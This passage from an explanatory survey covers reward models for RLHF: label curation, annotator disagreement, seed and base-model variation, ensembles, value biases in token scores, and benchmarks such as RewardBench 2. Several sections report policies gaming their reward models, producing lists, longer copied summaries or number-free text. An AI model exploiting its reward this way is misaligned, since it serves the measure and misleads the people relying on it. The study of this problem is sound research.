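Another option is to collect different data. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that votes also don't indicate which prompts matter most. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, or correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same reward gap.

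Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. Labelers reported that each judgment took only about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary choice. On held-out comparisons, a model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts people gave with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage may come from the units, since only the first model was trained on amounts.

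Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may not be realistic. The researchers also divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts, so that people who named large sums for everything wouldn't dominate. This makes sense if the sums reflect wealth or habit, but it removes any real difference in how much people care overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

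### Dropping or correcting doubtful labels

Some developers leave out pairs without a clear winner. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's early project excluded ties and comparisons where the annotator had only the weakest preference.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the training comparisons generally made their reward model less accurate. Comparisons that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing comparisons by the annotators who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

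*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also found that filtering can go too far. Discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward sharply reduced performance. The researchers concluded that close pairs are useful, but losing so much data could also explain the drop. The rewards came from checklists, not human votes.

Other teams have had more success using reward models to find bad labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. For about 26% of comparisons, at most three of the eight agreed with the human choice. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose a response that advised the user to ask the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

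The team then had three people judge 160 of the pairs again and analysed the unreliable labels. Of the labels that contradicted all eight models and most of the new annotators, 64% were clear mistakes. But where the new annotators disagreed, only 2% of the unreliable labels were mistakes, and 94% came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds. A committee of reward models can therefore find many real errors, but a developer who also uses it to decide contested pairs is mostly replacing people's preferences with the models' outputs.

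There is also a risk of circularity. Yeh and colleagues report that a policy trained on their cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data, with GPT-4 as the judge. If reward models and AI judges both favor long or neatly formatted answers, cleaning will shift the data toward such answers, and the judge will rate the resulting policy as an improvement. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) recommends similar filtering for public datasets, partly because their labels often disagree with an independent reward model, but that disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

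Lin and colleagues used an even more circular filter. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, then kept the pairs with the largest gaps between its scores and trained a new model on those. The filter seems to find clearer comparisons. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the data, it agreed with the human label for 83% of the pairs with the largest gaps but fewer than half of those with the smallest. However, part of the improvement they report is in "calibrated accuracy", which they calculate from the size of the new model's score gaps, so a more confident model can do better on this measure without ranking more pairs correctly.

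### Human checking at scale

The strongest evidence for curation comes from the AI company Skywork. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People checked only a small part of the pairs.

In the first stage, annotators verified labels under a detailed protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then retrieved up to eight new, similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and up to two for a pair it got right with 75% confidence. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

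The second stage involved no people. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs. It kept a pair from the remaining millions if the pair's label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. If a label contradicted the best first-stage model, AI judges judged the pair again, using human-checked examples.

Adding 12 million pairs without curation didn't improve on the initial reward model at all. Tests of a single round of the first stage showed which steps mattered. Curation by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test of the annotators' working conditions, the score started at 71.0:

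| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the team had found that the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. That choice may therefore account for the whole 0.4-point gain from a quick human reading. The large gain came when people had the time, tools and instructions to check the answers.

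A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of an early version of the dataset), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Many of the discarded pairs became useful once the team swapped the winner and the loser, which suggests that their labels had been wrong rather than merely uncertain.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their annotators, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Their dataset probably had fewer bad labels to remove, and because it held only about 65,000 comparisons, each one discarded was a larger loss. Skywork started with a huge pool in which AI models had produced many of the labels, and it corrected labels as well as removing them. Filtering is more likely to help when the dataset is large and has many bad labels, and when the check uses information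 that the original annotator didn't have.

### When several answers are acceptable

Even careful checking won't reveal a right label if both responses are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

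In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted.

That figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable when they don't have to choose one, but only participants' written reasons can show whether these answers reflect different viewpoints.

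The researchers didn't train a reward model, and the harm would depend on whether the labels were soft or set by majority vote. If people are evenly split between two good answers, soft labels teach the reward model to score both the same, and the policy can use either. With majority labels, an answer that gets a few more votes by chance is marked as clearly better.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward functions instead of one. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, about 60% of the functions should score A higher. Halving the error the developer will accept takes about twice as many functions. Each function produces its own policy, and someone still has to decide which policy a user gets.

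### Setting one standard on purpose

A developer may not want to represent everyone's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary according to their own judgment and hired annotators to apply that definition. Their instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to matching its style. An annotator who cared most about style was therefore making a mistake, even if other readers might have shared that preference. Whitfill and Slocum also treat the developer's preference as the target and say they aren't trying to combine different people's preferences.

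This is a legitimate choice, because a developer is responsible for how its product behaves, and annotators can learn a written standard and critics can dispute it. Letting the votes decide gives the decision to whoever the developer happened to hire, which isn't neutral either. A shared standard also makes majority votes and reliability weights, both described above, easier to defend. Both depend on there being a right answer, and under a shared standard there is one, at least when the instructions are clear enough.

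The case for a single standard is strongest for factual accuracy and safety. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues for several reward functions but accepts that a single standard may be reasonable for safety. The case is weaker for personal values, where *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proposal to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. A developer could use a strict standard for prompts about facts or safety and soft labels for prompts about personal values, but would need a rule for prompts that involve both, such as a request for medical advice that depends on religious beliefs.

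A standard doesn't remove the need to handle disagreement, because even the researchers who wrote the summarisation instructions often disagreed when they applied them.

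## Retraining to see how much depends on the seed and the base model

Even when the labels are settled, many different reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose that in every comparison the more accurate response is also the longer one. A model that rewards accuracy and a model that rewards length would both get every comparison right, but they would rank a short correct answer and a long wrong one in opposite orders. Real data are less uniform, but no dataset covers every kind of response, so the same problem arises. Researchers call it underspecification. Models from different training runs have nearly the same held-out accuracy but behave differently on unfamiliar responses.

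Two reward models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each is right on 70% of comparisons, they could disagree on up to 60% of them, which would happen if they never made the same mistake.

The reward model a developer gets depends partly on chance. The seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. The base model's developer also used a seed to train it. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers change one of them, retrain on the same comparisons and see what differs.

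### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three model sizes, they trained five copies of T5, a small Google language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in their seed, which set each copy's starting values and its sample of web text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which made 25 reward models per size. Two of their tasks, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's early data, used human comparisons.

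Held-out accuracy barely varied among the 25 reward models. The researchers then had each model pick the best of 16 responses to the same prompt and counted how often two models picked the same one.

| Task | Size of reward model (parameters) | Held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | Same top pick, different pretraining seeds | Same top pick, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 45% | 70% |
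| | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 39% | 65% |
| | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 40% | 57% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 41% | 62% |
| | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 41% | 58% |
| | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 44% | 55% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses for more than half of the prompts at every size. Random picks would match 6% of the time. Models with the same pretraining seed chose the same response more often, but this difference shrank as the models grew, so a bigger base model did not make the outcome more stable.

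A different pick doesn't always matter, since two of the 16 responses may be almost equally good. The scores that the other copies give to a pick are more informative. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.2 points on its own scale. The gain was 2.0 points when measured with copies that had the same pretraining seed, and 1.7 points, or about three-quarters of the original gain, with copies that had a different one. Some shrinkage is expected, because choosing the highest-scoring response tends to select responses that the model overrates. But that doesn't explain why the gain shrank less with copies from the same pretraining run, which had probably inherited some of the same errors.

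As the policy trained on summaries with reinforcement learning, the retrained reward models' rankings of its new responses became less correlated with each other, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

A reward model's average score can also be stable across seeds while its score on one kind of task varies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports results for reward models trained with five different seeds. Their overall benchmark scores varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores on a subset of prompts with several equally good answers varied by 0.072. That variation fell to 0.008 when the team held the starting values and data order constant, so most of it did not come from the hardware.

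Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, changed even less between models. They partly trained one reward model from Google's Gemma-2B on about 50,000 comparisons and added nine more output layers, or heads. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the ten heads, all on the same comparisons. The heads' scores for a single response had a typical standard deviation of almost 2 points, enough to raise the response's predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 88%.

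Some of that spread could come from the arbitrary zero point of the scores, so the researchers also looked at the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This gap varied substantially too, which a constant shift in the scores can't explain. The heads may still have ranked the responses the same way, because gaps of 2 and 6 favour the same response. The heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting values.

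### Combining several reward models

If the copies make different mistakes, a developer can cancel some of those mistakes by combining the copies' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and tried several ways of combining the scores, including taking the average and taking the lowest. Taking the lowest is more cautious than averaging because a response then needs a high score from every model.

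Taking the lowest score requires an extra step in training, because the level of the scores is arbitrary. One member's scores for a prompt might all be 10 points higher than the other members' scores. That member would never supply the lowest score, so it would have no influence. The team therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Averaging doesn't need this term, because adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the order of the responses.

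The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, for the largest reward models. An even larger reward model, trained on the same data, judged which response was better.

| What chose the response | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
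| Five pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Five pretraining seeds, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Because the judge had been trained on the same comparisons, it could make the same errors as the ensembles. The researchers therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the single reward models significantly worse than the ensembles, but its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on helpfulness.

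In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters instead of human annotators to label the comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, then trained five much smaller reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

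With the noisy labels, choosing the best response by the ensemble's average score eventually lowered the true score as the number of responses grew to 12,500. Choosing by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented this fall. Ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 75% over single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the policy improved much less.

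The different set-ups probably explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. When a reward model defines the truth, its biases can't count as errors. If the gold model overrated lists, a policy that wrote only lists would look successful. The label flips were also random, unlike a mistake that most annotators share. Coste and colleagues' result is good evidence that ensembles help against errors that arise by chance in training, but their experiment could not reveal errors that reward models share with annotators.

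Banerjee and colleagues instead strengthened the KL penalty wherever their ten heads gave conflicting scores. This cut the estimated chance that a small policy would end up worse than its starting point from 29% to 5%, with about the same average reward. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall, because their formula multiplies the penalty by the variance of the scores, which was mostly well above 1 in their tests.

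Running five full reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that need less compute, such as several heads on a shared model, small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against reward hacking than shared-model heads did. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles gave less protection when their members had more in common.

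### Errors that survive averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what policies wrote after training on an ensemble. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, and the share was the same among chosen and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models, or with the ensemble average, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

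The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members disagree mostly about borderline cases. On responses far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can achieve. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the error of their average has variance

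$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five models and independent errors, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60%, the same as with 1.7 independent models. With 100 models, it still falls only to 50.5%, and at this correlation no ensemble can reduce the variance more than two independent models would.

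Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose all five models give a response a score of 3. The correct score may be 3, or it may be 1, with all five scores 2 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same either way, so only outside evidence, such as a careful human judgment or a test that checks the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

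Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the best policy for its average score approaches the best policy for the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, that policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead.

Using different model families should reduce the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems and averaged the verdicts of four language models from different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. These evaluators answered questions about each solution and were not reward models trained on comparisons, so the test is only indirectly relevant to RLHF.

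### Scoring every one-word answer

All of these experiments sample responses from a policy, so they can miss whatever the policy rarely writes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead tested every possible single-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten public reward models, nine of them from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard, score every token in their vocabularies, including symbols and pieces of code. A model built on Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, and one built on Llama 3 has about 128,000.

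Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

The researchers also had the ten models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on pairs of them. The average rank correlation between two reward models (Kendall's tau) was 0.55, which means they agreed on the order of a random pair of items about 78% of the time. A reward model agreed with the website's visitors about 65% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, another ranked "sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

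It is harder to tell from these ten models what caused the differences. The base model on its own was clearly associated with the pattern of correlations. But a model's position on RewardBench predicted the pattern much better, and adding the base model improved that prediction only a little. The three largest models were all Gemma-based and all near the top of the leaderboard, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

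The scores also depended on how the question was framed. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, the scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones. For the worst thing ever, this pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. It makes sense for a reward model to score "murder" higher when the prompt asks for the worst thing. But the two rankings were not exact opposites, which is less reassuring. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few evasive answers, such as "depends", scored high on both.

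Christian and colleagues suggest that asking people to pick the better response, as is usual, may teach reward models to tell good responses apart more precisely than bad ones. This would matter for safety training, which relies on distinctions among bad responses. They did not test this by training a model on comparisons in which people picked the worse response.

The most troubling scores are for words that name groups of people. The Llama-based model described above gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token, below almost all of the code fragments. Visitors to the website ranked "Black people" around 200th on its list, while the average reward model ranked it around 6,600th. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

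When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short phrases, they found "Jews" among the answers to both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing" questions. A reward model that had simply learned hostility to the group should have scored the word high as an answer to the "worst thing" question. A more plausible explanation, which the researchers also favour, is that the names of such groups appear often in the rejected responses of safety data, so the reward model learned to penalise any mention of them. A policy trained on these scores might then avoid mentioning the groups even in harmless contexts. The training data are too poorly documented to confirm this explanation.

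### Freedom from Llama, love from Gemma

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of the base model. It used a psychologists' dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). It also expanded the test to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

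Among ten leading public reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply scoring some words high regardless of the question. The difference was moderate, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked answers. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

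Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the team trained its own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The same difference appeared. It was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The researchers also found it in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training. It appeared there in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they compared and generally grew with model size.

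More comparisons helped, but how much depended on the base model:

| Base models | Comparisons used in training | Difference between the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Clear |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and either of the others | About 100,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

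The last row is not a fair test of the amount of data, because the other team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too. The researchers' own models have a similar limitation because they were trained with LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might have closed the gap sooner. The researchers also appear to have trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, so the seed could have influenced individual results. But the seed is unlikely to explain a pattern that also appears in ten public models and in the base models.

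The question of whether freedom is greater than love has no correct answer, and few comparisons of ordinary chatbot responses bear on it. This may be why so many comparisons were needed. Where the comparisons don't settle a question, the reward model's scores reflect the base model's existing tendencies, so a developer who picks Llama over Gemma for its accuracy also gets Llama's tendencies.

### Are one-word answers a fair test?

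Reward models learn from full responses, and users rarely ask for the greatest thing ever in one word, so the scores may only show how a reward model extrapolates to inputs it will never receive in practice. Christian and colleagues accept that short answers limit which questions they can study. They reply that the results held across all 54 prompts and that the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers. But those answers came from an algorithm that swaps tokens to push the score up or down, and many were ungrammatical strings of words, symbols and emoji, which are little closer to normal use.

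*RewardBench 2* (2025) is better evidence because it used ordinary full-length responses. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also differed in how they scored complete summaries and chatbot answers.

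So the base model influences scores on realistic text. It is much less certain that a preference for "freedom" over "love" reaches users, because neither study by Christian and colleagues trained a policy on the reward models. The KL penalty would also keep the policy close to its own starting model, whose biases may differ from the reward model's.

### Counting how often the top picks differ

A team can run a version of this check on its own reward model by training, say, five copies on the same comparisons with different seeds. It then takes 500 prompts that no copy has seen, samples 16 responses to each from the current policy, and records which one each copy scores highest. For each of the ten pairs of copies, the team calculates the share of prompts on which the two copies' top-scoring responses differ, then averages the ten shares.

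Retrained copies of a reward model disagree on the best response much more often when there are more responses to choose from. On Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries, copies with different pretraining seeds picked different ones about 20% of the time when choosing between two responses, 55 to 61% with 16, and 70 to 74% with 64. A team that plans to use best-of-64 should therefore test with 64 responses per prompt.

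The team should also check how much each disagreement matters. If one copy scores its own pick 2.1 and the other copy's pick 2.0, either response is acceptable. If it scores the other pick −0.5, at least one copy is badly wrong, and a person should read both responses. Prompts with such large gaps are also good candidates for new human comparisons.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed will understate the problem because all the copies share the same base model. Few teams can afford to pretrain a language model five times, but most can start one or two copies from a different public model. If those copies disagree with the others far more than the others disagree with each other, the base model matters more than the seed, and adding more seeds to an ensemble won't help much. Repeating the count on responses from the trained policy is also useful, because agreement tends to fall as the policy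 moves away from its starting point.

Even when the count is low, all the copies may share some errors. To look for those, the team needs people to judge some of the responses that every copy ranked first, starting with those least like the training data.

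## Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons and benchmarks

Retraining shows how much a reward model depends on chance, but not whether its rankings are right. To check that, a team usually keeps some comparisons out of training and measures how often the model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. This share is called held-out accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on the test sets from Anthropic's and OpenAI's early projects. That range is probably a little low, since the largest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained reached 71.4% on OpenAI's summaries. Because the limit is uncertain, a model that scores 68% may have learned nearly everything it can from the labels, or it may still have more to learn from them.

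### What the percentage hides

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of errors. Suppose model M ranks three pairs correctly by 1 point each and a fourth incorrectly by 0.1, while model N ranks three correctly by 0.1 each and the fourth incorrectly by 6. Both are 75% accurate, but a policy trained on N's scores would gain far more reward from the kind of response N overrates than from everything N gets right.

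Easy pairs can also make a weak model look good. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses, reports easy and hard pairs separately. In the easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an average of 67.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a model from 2024. That average obscures a large gap, since the model gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

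Test responses may also differ from those the reward model will score in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, whereas benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models. The paper also found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training, regardless of how accurate the model is.

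### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench was the first public benchmark for reward models. Lambert and colleagues avoided most annotator disagreement by using pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. The 2,985 pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Many of the prompts and responses came from existing evaluations. Some pairs were very easy, such as a set that compared responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Even small reward models got 100% on some sets. The best model at the time scored 89.0% overall, 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on difficult chat.

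*RewardBench 2* replaced most of this material. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests people typed into a chatbot, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. Each prompt outside the Ties set has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The last column of the table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average.

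| Set | Prompts | The right response | How the team established it | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two AI judges had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program checked the rule | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Has the correct answer | Majority of AI answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
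| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfil | Written criteria, an AI judge and a check by hand | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | The wrong responses answer an altered question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand | 81.2% |

The Ties set tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated correct answers.

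If red scores 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0, the model passes both tests. If red scores 6.0 instead, the model fails the second test because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop probably comes from the format, since a model must rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the RewardBench 2 items into pairs and left out the Ties set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.1% of these pairs right, compared with about 80% on the same five sets with four responses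 per prompt. Scores in the two formats are therefore not comparable, but papers report both as RewardBench 2.

Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the original RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were closely related among reward models that the RewardBench 2 team trained itself. The relationship was weaker among other developers' models, as we would expect if those developers had been aiming for high scores on RewardBench.

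The top model, from the Skywork project described earlier, averages 84.1%, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter AI judge at 82.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a comparison from June, it still leads the reward models that output a single score. On RM-Bench, a version trained on Skywork's larger dataset gets 96.0% overall and 93.5% on the hard pairs. Most of the AI judges in the RewardBench 2 table date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

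A reward model that does well on general benchmarks may not do well on specialised work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for instruction following, images, answers based on retrieved documents, and agents, and concludes that evaluation depends heavily on the task and domain.

### Do high scores lead to better policies?

RewardBench 2 also tests whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n sampling, a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The paper then calculates how well the policy would have done if it had always given the response that a particular reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the average result on the seven evaluations had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The benchmark's factuality set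 was the best single predictor overall, and its mathematics set was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose between the top few, because a correlation tends to be higher when the models vary widely in quality, as these did. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

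Reinforcement learning produced a very different result. The team trained the same policy with PPO in 17 runs, each with a different reward model, and averaged the policy's scores on nine tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own line, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
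| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From the policy's own line, with different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very poor reward models either barely improved the policy or made it much worse. But among decent reward models from the same lineage as the policy, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. A reward model that scored 49.8% on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2, and one that scored 68.7% raised it to 59.8.

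The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16. But after PPO with the top-scoring one, which scored 72.9% on the benchmark, the policy's score was 54.5, almost the same as before training. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse than expected from their benchmark scores.

The Llama-based reward models were closely related to the policy, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The team did not test more distant model families in PPO because a reward model that uses a different tokenizer is hard to combine with the policy. There were only five mismatched runs, but the gap remained when the team reran them with a weaker KL penalty, and scores on three other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, were just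 as misleading. The paper does not establish why the mismatch is so harmful.

The researchers advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top-scoring reward model instead of the finished model. For best-of-n, downloading a leading model is reasonable. For PPO, developers should apply the leading model's data and training methods to a model from the same lineage as the policy, and use training prompts that resemble those the policy will see.

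In the team's own experiments, combining two sources of comparisons gave a higher average score than using either alone, for every base model on which it tried all three options. A second pass through the data sometimes helped too, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

### Two warnings from 2024

Earlier work had cast doubt on benchmark accuracy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time. The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its scores determined which responses counted as chosen and rejected. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies.

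The best policy gained 38 points on Arena's rating scale, enough to beat the original model in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular, and most or all had done well on RewardBench, but those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that voters rated lower.

Accuracy on a separate set of Arena votes was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine policies, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures across many types of prompt, so the best correlation is probably partly luck. A reward model's results on its weakest types of prompt predicted the rating better than its average did. The researchers attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

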